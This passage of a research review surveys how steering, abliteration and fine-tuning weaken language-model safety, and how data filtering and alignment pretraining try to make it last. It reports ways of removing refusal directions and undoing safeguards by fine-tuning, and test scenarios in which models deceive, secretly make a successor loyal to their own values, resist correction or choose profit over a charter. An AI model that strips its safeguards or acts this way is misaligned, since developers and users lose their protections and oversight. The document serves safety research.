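The formula also separates universal properties from near-universal ones, because steering can amplify even a few exceptions in the data. If one document in a thousand breaks a rule, the variance is 0.001 × 0.999. Steering with a χ² of 1 could then raise the violation rate by at most 3.2 percentage points, while steering with a χ² of 100 could raise it by up to 32 points. To make half the outputs break the rule, χ² would have to be about 249.

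Rajendran divides the variance into differences within categories and between them. For example, brightness varies both among pictures of beaches and between beaches and coal mines. Controls such as a guidance setting, which pushes an image generator harder toward its prompt, mostly act within a category, while selecting which categories to draw from acts between them. For a model that generates crystal structures, 98% of the variance in one electrical property, the band gap, was between chemical compositions. Selecting compositions shifted the average band gap by 2.71 electronvolts, while a built-in control for the same property shifted it by 0.003. In the image tests, selecting categories reached a χ² of around 100, compared with 1 to 1.6 for the guidance setting at its strongest.

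The bound doesn't protect a universal property, though, because it only covers the kinds of output found in the training data. Rajendran makes no prediction for other outputs and notes that a model can exceed the bound on them. Real models do produce kinds of output absent from their training data, as image generators trained only on pictures of six dots did. Activation steering can take a model even further from its training data. Rajendran tested image and crystal generators, not language models, and discusses activation steering only in relation to other work.

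A person who wants to steer a model can also look outside its training data for a contrast. They can give a model trained on polite text some rude letters to read and compare its activations with those for polite text. The resulting vector may work poorly, because the model had no reason to represent rudeness separately from other unfamiliar features. This objection is a weaker form of the original argument, and researchers have tested something close to it.

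### Steering away from toxicity

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The forum text, nearly all of it toxic, made up 0% to 25% of the training data. They suspected that a model that rarely sees toxic text would represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated features, so steering the model away from toxicity would also disturb those features.

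They first checked this in a tiny network that had to fit twelve features into activations of four numbers. As they gave the network more data on a rare feature, that feature's direction overlapped less with the others. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the activations distinguished toxic from harmless text better if the models had been trained on the forum text.

The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity and scored the toxicity of their outputs from 0 to 100. They also measured the models' loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering worsened their predictions.

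| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Loss, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and its loss hardly rose. Toxicity under steering was lowest with a 10% share of forum text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

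Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on forum text by 0.61 nats per token, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. Steering strongly enough to nearly eliminate a trait can therefore considerably damage the model's language ability.

These results only partly support the weaker argument. The clean model was harder to steer precisely, but steering still halved its toxicity score, so it had a usable direction despite its nearly clean training data. Without steering it scored 41.4, so training on clean text didn't make its outputs clean. The test prompts included toxic passages and openings chosen to bring out toxic continuations, both unlike most of the web text it learned from.

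Li, Chen and colleagues steered only away from toxicity. A well-separated direction would presumably also make it easier to steer toward toxicity, by reversing the sign of the vector. If so, adding toxic text to the training data would help a company that controls how its model runs, but it could also help someone who downloads the weights and wants toxic output.

They also attacked the models with automatically optimized strings. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about equally often on the clean model (80%) and on the one trained with 10% forum text (82%). Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 prompts per test, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could easily be due to chance. All the models were small, and the forum differs from ordinary web text in many ways besides toxicity, so the best share of toxic text for a larger model could be quite different.

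### Removing the refusal direction

In many models, refusals depend heavily on a single direction in the activations. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safer pretraining data makes refusals less dependent on this direction. The study used six models that Maini and colleagues had trained with different combinations of filtering, rewritten text, example refusals and warning tags, plus four widely used models. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, once in its original state and once with the direction removed.

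| Pretraining data | Refusals of harmful requests after removal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | Fell considerably, from the highest starting level |
| The same, with warning tags | Changed little |
| The same, with example refusals | Fell less than without them |
| All of these combined | Almost unchanged |

The model pretrained only on safe text is the most relevant to universal properties. As far as the filter could ensure, its pretraining corpus contained no harmful text, but this did not prevent a drop in refusals when the researchers removed the direction. The model probably learned to refuse mainly in post-training, and what it learned there could be removed separately.

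Ordinary safety tests can be misleading. The model trained on safe and rewritten text had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests in its original state, so a developer who tested the models only in that state would have ranked it first. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant signals over more of the model's activations, so removing one direction does less damage. The outcomes fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how widely the signals were spread. They also describe training on refusals alone as fragile, although none of the six safety-pretrained models isolates the effect of refusal training.

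Among the other models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none. So safety pretraining of this kind isn't the only thing that can make refusals withstand the removal of this direction. Another possible explanation is that the attack removed the wrong direction in Qwen3.

The tests are too small to support a guarantee even for the best model. If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The judge, another AI model, recorded only whether a response was a refusal, so complying with nothing dangerous in the answer counted the same as giving a harmful one. The researchers also removed only one direction with one method, while someone with the weights could remove several, intervene more strongly, or train the model further.

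## Does a universal property survive further training?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which hold everything a model learned in pretraining. A guarantee that a property will last must therefore hold for training data the original developer may never see. Some properties weaken even when the new data is unrelated to them, while missing knowledge can be hard to restore.

### Why fine-tuning protects nothing by default

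Fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new data alone. The old corpus plays no part in the calculation, however large it was. For a small training step of size η, the loss on the old data changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

If the dot product of the gradients of the old and new losses is positive, a small training step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, and the procedure has no rule for stopping the training when this happens.

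Suppose a model's log-odds of opening a letter politely (the logarithm of the odds of polite to rude) are the sum of two weights, 2 and 3. The total of 5 makes 99.3% of letters polite. We then train the model on arithmetic, which uses only the second weight and works best when that weight is −1. The log-odds fall to 1, and only 73% of letters are polite, although the new data contained no letters.

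In a real network, a learned behavior depends on many weights, and the effects of changing them partly cancel out. Further training on unrelated data therefore often does little damage to the behavior, but the training objective doesn't limit how much damage it can do.

### Silent data and contradicting data

Arithmetic data neither supports nor contradicts politeness, because a sum is neither polite nor rude, but rude letters contradict it. Harmless data can also contradict a property. Math answers without safety reflections contradict the rule that a reflection follows every passage, and unmarked web text contradicts the rule that all text carries a watermark.

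Contradicting examples also have far more influence than supporting ones once a model has learned a rule well. Suppose the rule is a choice between two tokens, and the model picks the right one with probability *p*. With plain gradient steps, a supporting example raises the log-odds of the right token in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a contradicting example lowers them in proportion to *p*. When *p* is 99.9%, a contradicting example moves the log-odds 999 times as far as a supporting example does.

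In this simplified model, the log-odds grow only with the logarithm of the number of supporting examples, so a thousand times as much text adds about 6.9 to them. A property that holds in trillions of tokens is therefore much less secure than you would expect from the size of the corpus.

Early damage is also hard to notice. If a model breaks a rule 0.1% of the time and its log-odds of following it fall by 3, it will break the rule 2% of the time. A second fall of 3 raises the rate to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%.

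### Whether models drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, and they call this tendency elasticity. If they are right, a property that is universal in the pretraining data is more likely to survive further training, because a model moved away from it would tend to drift back.

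Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Good prediction allows good compression, because likely text can have a short code, and the average code length corresponds to the training loss. They imagine one compressor of limited size that has to handle three datasets: a large one for pretraining (*D*₁), a small one for alignment (*D*₂), and an even smaller one that represents later fine-tuning (*D*₃). Its probabilities are an average over the three, weighted by size. As *D*₃ grows, compression of the other two gets worse at rates related by

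$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂, and Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, performance on the alignment data deteriorates on the order of 1,000 times as fast as performance on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the soft one stretches more.

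The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning uses only *D*₃, and the earlier datasets matter only through the starting weights, so the size ratio has no direct role. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that the proof assumes a Pareto distribution for each dataset.

In one of two tests of the idea, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved every model at three points. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower for the later versions in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different texts, so the lower loss might only mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

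In the other experiment, two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before leveling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as elasticity predicts. But the second stage's data contradicted the first's, which would have lowered the scores even without any pull toward pretraining.

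*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account. They split the effect of each fine-tuning step into a pull toward the new data and a "rebound" away from what the model currently writes. The two parts cancel when the new data matches the model's own output. In the simplest version, the rebound against a learned behavior is proportional to

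$$p\sum_i q_i^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the model shows the behavior and *q*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token when it does. If every refusal starts with the same token, the sum is 1. If refusals start with any of ten equally likely tokens, it is 0.1. Safety learned from repetitive examples should therefore wear off faster.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a variety of styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, whether the further training used unsafe answers or Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the results agree with the theory but don't confirm its details.

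Models first trained to misbehave also recovered within a few steps of benign fine-tuning. Elasticity can explain this too, since the starting point was again the pretrained model. In another test, a model was trained, then trained in reverse until its score was back near the original level, and then given the first training again. It relearned faster the longer the first round had been, which elasticity doesn't explain. Two models with the same score were evidently in different internal states. The same was true of bad behavior, so a model repaired by benign training may relapse after a few steps of malicious training.

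Some models don't drift back at all. After further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) stayed at the level of misalignment they had reached by the end of post-training. Another model, which had seen safety reflections in every pretraining passage, stopped producing them when fine-tuned on answers without any. These results make it hard to rely on elasticity to protect a pretrained property. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that behavior added late from a small, repetitive dataset is easy to undo.

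### Equal scores, unequal retention

The timing of the relevant data might affect what lasts, even if the size of the pretraining corpus doesn't settle it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), using a model with 135 million weights. They pretrained it on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on writing about music until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. Across versions of the model, they varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it.

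Right after post-training, all the versions had nearly the same loss on music text. After the chemistry training, those with more early exposure had forgotten less. A developer who compared them only before release would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

The versions with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which could have explained the result. So Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music document once, either during pretraining or afterward. Moving more documents into pretraining raised the loss after post-training but improved retention after the chemistry stage. The best split put some documents in pretraining and some afterward.

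Their theoretical explanation is that early exposure lets the model represent the skill in specialized features, which later training is less likely to disturb. In the letter-writing example, for instance, if politeness had depended only on a weight of 5 that arithmetic never used, the model would still have been polite 99.3% of the time at first, and it would have stayed that way.

The music data was between 30 and 300 million tokens, or roughly 0.3% to 3% of the pretraining text. So a property may gain some durability from pretraining even if it appears in only a small part of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they used instruction-following data in place of music or chemistry, and in a model with 1 billion weights. However, all of these tests measured loss on text, and a model could keep a low loss on polite letters even if its behavior under pressure changed.

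### Harmless conversations that removed a safeguard

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is a clear example of benign data undoing safety that researchers had added late. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that lacked its refusal direction and complied with harmful requests. They made it safer by penalizing activations flagged by probes, which are simple classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's activations, and they kept updating the probes as the model changed. The resulting model rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one version explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

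The researchers then fine-tuned this model and the original Llama on the same 400 conversations and scored both models' answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Fine-tuning data | Probe-trained model | Original Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 400 harmless conversations | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 320 harmless, 80 harmful | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models looked equally safe. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations removed almost all of the probe-trained model's safety and left the original nearly unchanged. Once a fifth of the conversations were harmful, both models became unsafe. Testing with harmless data alone would therefore have made the original model's safety look more durable than it was.

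The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the probe training only slightly changed a model that was still inclined to comply, and that further training overrode this change. The harmless conversations may also have contradicted the new behavior, because the probe-trained models often answered harmful requests with evasive or garbled text, and training on hundreds of clear, helpful answers would undo that.

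Steering gave the opposite ranking. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, the original Llama's harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, while the probe-trained model's rose only from 0.13 to 0.17. A different version of the AI judge scored this test. A model's resistance to changes in its activations is therefore poor evidence that it will resist changes to its weights.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

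A few hundred examples can reverse a model's habit of refusing, and training on unrelated data can disturb it by accident. Missing knowledge is harder to restore because someone has to supply many separate facts. If a model has never read what 10,000 invented drugs do, no amount of training on poetry will teach it. An attacker would need thousands of sentences about the drugs.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the corpus. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific papers about the filtered topics.

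The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles instead didn't change their scores on biothreat questions. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards used for comparison, is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working under the same benign training.

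O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

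Filtering did not make behavior similarly durable. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because those come from a small subset of documents, while toxicity or a willingness to comply requires no precise knowledge. This is consistent with the finding that models can put together harmful answers from safe text, but it remains a hypothesis.

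### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model still saw these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model didn't see them either.

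With placeholders, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text so poorly that an ordinary model could have matched it with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representation of a topic. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and the document-filtered one needed 1.5 times as many.

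The token-filtered model could still learn how to handle medical questions. After the same refusal training, it declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. To do this, it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar words. It was much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't use this method to set different rules for different filtered subjects.

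### 300 million tokens or 100,000

The document-filtered model in *DETER* seems far more fragile than O'Brien and colleagues' models, as it matched its unfiltered counterpart after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. *DETER* mainly tested whether actively suppressing a subject during pretraining would make it harder to restore. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, raising the model's loss on them.

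The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
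| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required training by about 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Suppression had little effect on general text, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a different active method, training on false statements about biothreats, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

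Token filtering looks much weaker here than in Rathi and Radford's comparison, where it beat the unlearning method RMU by a factor of 13. This is probably partly because *DETER* applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, which gave RMU an advantage.

The gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens has several likely causes, and the most important is probably that the studies used different measures. Loss on medical papers depends on vocabulary, phrasing and layout as well as facts, and a model can learn the first three from a small sample. O'Brien and colleagues' questions required facts. In *DETER*, the largest suppressed model reached the target loss on medical papers, but after a longer attack it was still worse than the merely filtered model at predicting correct answers to medical questions.

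The standard to match was also lower in *DETER*, whose largest unfiltered model had seen only about 20 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens, and it answered half the questions on the original biothreat test correctly. Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with nutrition, biology and everyday life, so a filter leaves much related material in place. Biothreat knowledge is narrower, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to.

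Finally, the attacker in *DETER* used whichever learning rate and schedule reached the target soonest. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their attacks but acknowledge that better ones probably exist. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither number is a general measure of how long filtering lasts. Nobody has run both tests on the same model, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

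### Replaying old data

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. If a share *r* of the training examples comes from the old data, the objective becomes

$$L=(1-r)\,L_{\text{new}}+r\,L_{\text{old}}$$

A step that damages the old behavior now raises part of the loss, so training pushes the weights back toward that behavior. In the letter-writing example, including a few polite letters among the sums would raise the first weight, compensating for the fall in the second.

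Replay works best when the new data neither shows nor contradicts the property. For instance, the few safety examples that Minder and colleagues mixed into their chemistry data were enough to restore a low rate of harmful answers. When the new data contradicts the property on the same prompts, a model that fits the mixture perfectly will show the property only as often as the mixture does. If 10% of the letters are polite and 90% are rude, it will be polite 10% of the time. If the prompts differ, the model can learn both behaviors and switch between them, as the inoculated models did.

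Feng and colleagues also used replay earlier, mixing web text into post-training. Both this and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved what the model retained after the later chemistry stage and added to the benefit of early exposure. The original developer can take these steps alone, whereas replay during the final fine-tuning depends on whoever runs it.

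Once the weights are public, a well-meaning user with suitable examples may agree to replay them during further training, but an attacker has no reason to. A developer can only make the attacker's training more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, so they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data. The biothreat papers and test questions they used, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous data, had cost their makers more than $200,000.

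## Can pretraining data alone instil a lasting disposition?

Developers can keep a model from learning about a subject by deleting text about it, but they cannot make a model honest this way. They can instead choose or add pretraining text that shows the conduct they want, a method called alignment pretraining. Two teams tested it in 2026 by training models from scratch. One added documents about AI systems that behave well, and the other inserted moral comments into ordinary web pages.

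Neither team put its property in all of the training data. The documents about AI made up about 1% of the tokens, and the comments appeared in about 10% of the documents, so the results show the effect of a modest amount of such text. Nobody has trained a comparable model on a corpus in which every document has the property.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains a lot about AI systems, from science fiction to research on how they might deceive people. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how AIs in stories tend to behave. If the AI in most stories turns against its makers, a model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" might do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment here means acting against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

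The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. Only the text about AI differed. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For another model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, along with about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's, which also explained why it avoided the alternative.

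The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which drew on a textbook. The table gives the results before any post-training.

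| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers point out that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The aligned documents also affected answers to questions they didn't cover, but the misaligned documents did not.

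### What post-training left in place

All four models then received the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested them again with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The baseline now made misaligned choices 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples 9%. Most of the gap between them remained, though it had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

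Post-training hardly helped the model pretrained with aligned examples. Its rate was 9% before post-training, and afterward it was 9% with the system prompt and 13% without it. The researchers think this is because the safety data in post-training covered toxic or dangerous user requests, while the test measured the AI's own conduct. The experiment therefore compared alignment pretraining with post-training that barely covered the subject of the test, so it may overstate how much pretraining matters in other settings.

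The researchers also tested OLMo 2, an openly released model of similar size that was not trained on their synthetic documents. With the same system prompt, it made misaligned choices only 8% of the time. OLMo 2 had different training data at every stage, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the low rate. But it shows that developers can reach the same score on this test without adding such documents.

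Unexpectedly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices less often than the baseline after post-training, at a rate of 21%. This may resemble the finding that models trained on some toxic text are easier to steer away from toxicity. However, when the researchers added the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was still about 42%.

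The advantage from the aligned examples lasted through benign fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. An early draft had reported that a shorter round of such training returned the baseline to its pretrained level of misalignment, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used more data and a slightly different mixture. The aligned model therefore seems to have kept its advantage because the new data didn't affect it, not because the model tended to revert to its pretrained behaviour.

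By contrast, when the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, every model began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. No pretraining mixture consistently reduced this. One model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

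### Order or content

The benefit could come from when the model read the documents or from what was in them. Researchers could test this by training the baseline model on the same documents after ordinary pretraining, then applying the same post-training. If that model did equally well, starting early would be unnecessary.

The researchers ran a similar test. They gave one model the aligned documents only in midtraining, and another model the documents only in a short extra stage after midtraining.

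| When the model read the aligned documents | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| After midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The documents' content seems to explain most of the effect. Documents added at the very end of pretraining did almost as well as documents spread throughout it, with about a tenth of the tokens. Scores before post-training were also a poor guide to final scores, since models that started at 1% and 9% both ended at 9%. The comparison doesn't include a model that gets the same material as example conversations during post-training, so we can't tell whether the documents needed to come before post-training.

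The documents' content was also close to that of the test. Even the test questions without matching documents had the same two-option format and covered similar risks, such as deception and power-seeking. When the researchers used fiction instead, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, the models improved much less. The researchers suggest that novels contain too much plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. The aligned documents made little difference to scores on a standard personality test. They appear to have taught the models how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma, which is narrower than a generally good character.

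### Moral reflections inside ordinary documents

Minder and colleagues wrote a character into their models' training text. They started from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and individual rights. Another language model read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it in the character's voice, citing any article that applied. On a page that advises shops to hide their fees, for example, the character might comment that customers can't agree to a cost they don't know about.

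The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared at random points in 51.4 million documents. Each reflection followed a special token that stands for the assistant. About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. The rest was a random sample of harmless text, included so that the model wouldn't associate the character only with harm. The classifier flagged far too much text. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category, it judged only 2.7% of them severe.

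The main models had 3 billion weights and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One group was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third in both periods. The comparison also included an ordinary model and one trained without the flagged documents. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers expressed the character's values and cited the constitution.

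Minder and colleagues wrote a test of 678 questions, each with four options, only one of which follows the constitution. The model with early reflections chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing. On a set of two-option moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, the model with early reflections picked a risky action, such as deception, 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model.

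Its priorities had changed too. Judging by its choices, it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the ordinary model put learning and creativity first. But the ordinary model did best in one category of dilemma, where it was the least likely to resist human attempts to correct it, so a character with stronger values isn't necessarily easier to control.

### Persona binding

In this work, a persona is the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that stays the same across everything one speaker writes. Minder and colleagues build on the hypothesis that a model learns to imitate many personas during pretraining, and that post-training determines which of them the assistant draws on. The reflections add a persona with known values, and post-training then has to attach the assistant to it, a step called persona binding.

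A simple calculation shows why this step matters. Suppose the new persona would choose the honest option 90% of the time and the model's other personas 50% of the time. If post-training gives the new persona a weight of *b*, the assistant's chance of being honest is

$$P(\text{honest})=0.9\,b+0.5\,(1-b)$$

The assistant is honest 82% of the time at a weight of 80%, but only 54% of the time at a weight of 10%. Raising the persona's honesty from 90% to 99% would add about 7 points in a well-bound assistant and less than 1 point in a poorly bound one. Real models probably don't blend personas this neatly, but the experiments showed the same dependence.

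Most of the measured benefit of early reflections appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model with early reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary model 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. After post-training, the gap grew to 11.5 points. On the moral dilemmas, it grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. However, Minder and colleagues gave the pretrained models the questions as plain text, which may not have elicited the character.

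They then replaced the answers in post-training with the original answers from the same public datasets, which didn't express the character's values. The early reflections no longer gave extra benefit on the moral dilemmas. For the model trained on reflections both early and late, the average success rate of attacks rose from 12% to 39%. Changing only the token that introduces the assistant had a small effect, so the binding depended mainly on the content of the answers.

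The models pretrained on text with a safety check after every passage had failed in the same way when post-training left the checks out. In both cases, the pretraining text alone did not determine how the assistant behaved, and the models still needed suitable post-training even when the property was in all the pretraining data.

Minder and colleagues also tested for effects of pretraining that post-training couldn't have supplied. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every post-training conversation that cited it, trained the model on the rest, and asked questions that would normally call for that article. The model with early reflections still cited these articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them.

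These citations must have come from pretraining, so the assistant adopted something from the character in the reflections. But the ordinary model had no way to cite articles it had never read, and four-fifths of the usual citations disappeared. Citing a principle is also much easier than following it. In the shipping experiments, models quoted their charter word for word and then chose profit.

### Early and late reflections

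Reflections added only in the final stage of pretraining did little to improve the model's values. On the moral dilemmas, the model with late reflections chose risky actions 19 points more often than the one with early reflections. But late reflections were at least as effective as early ones at making the model resistant to attacks. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent practice strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training.

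Documents added late in training worked well in *Alignment Pretraining*, which seems to contradict the result on values. The difference may be due to how closely the training text resembled the test. The documents about AI described situations much like those in the test questions, while the reflections commented on ordinary web pages and were tested with dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems. A model may need longer exposure to apply values in situations so unlike its training text. Earlier experiments on when to introduce safety data also found that the best time depended on how the model was run.

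The late reflections differed from the early ones in how the model trained on them, as well as when. In place of the usual last stage of pretraining, the model trained only on predicting reflections, with the documents as context. This stage probably doesn't explain the model's weaker results, because the model with both early and late reflections also went through it and kept its better values. However, that model had seen every reflection twice.

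The benefit of early reflections grew with scale. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models, which had 1.7 billion weights and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. In these models, early reflections reduced risky choices by only about 2 points compared with the ordinary model, and by 4 points compared with late reflections. In the larger models, the reductions were 18 and 19 points. On the harder questions about the constitution, the lead of early over late reflections was 7 points in the smaller models and 14 in the larger ones.

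This is encouraging for the method, since most safety techniques have to work on much larger models. But the trend has only two points, so it could easily change direction, and both the number of weights and the amount of text increased between them. The researchers trained one model per condition, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

Smaller experiments tested the design of the reflections. Models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution test. Putting reflections only in harmful documents, or only in harmless ones, weakened both the models' values and their resistance to attacks. Variety in the surrounding text therefore seems to matter, as one would expect if a model otherwise ties the character's values to one kind of document.

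### Fragile refusals and more durable values

Minder and colleagues stress-tested the finished models in three ways. They removed the refusal direction from the weights, replaced the familiar conversation format with a plain one, and continued training on chemistry material.

| Change to the model | Refusals | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | Collapsed in every model | Weakened, but models with early reflections kept their lead |
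| Conversation format replaced | Collapsed in every model | Barely changed |
| Further training on chemistry | Fell sharply in every model | Weakened, but models with early reflections kept their lead |

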